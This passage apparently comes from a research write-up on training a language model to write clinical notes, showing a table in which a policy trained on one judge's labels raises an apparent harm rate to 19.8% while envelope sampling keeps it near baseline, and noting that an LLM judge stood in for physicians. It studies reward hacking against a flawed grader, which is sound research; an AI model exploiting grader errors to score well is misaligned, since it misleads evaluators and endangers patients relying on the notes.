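| Starting policy | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm that the other judge caused, but it improved quality by only 0.007 over the starting policy. It also required an extra training run to produce the copy. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels and the final quality scores in place of physicians, so the results would treat any error in how it scores notes as quality.
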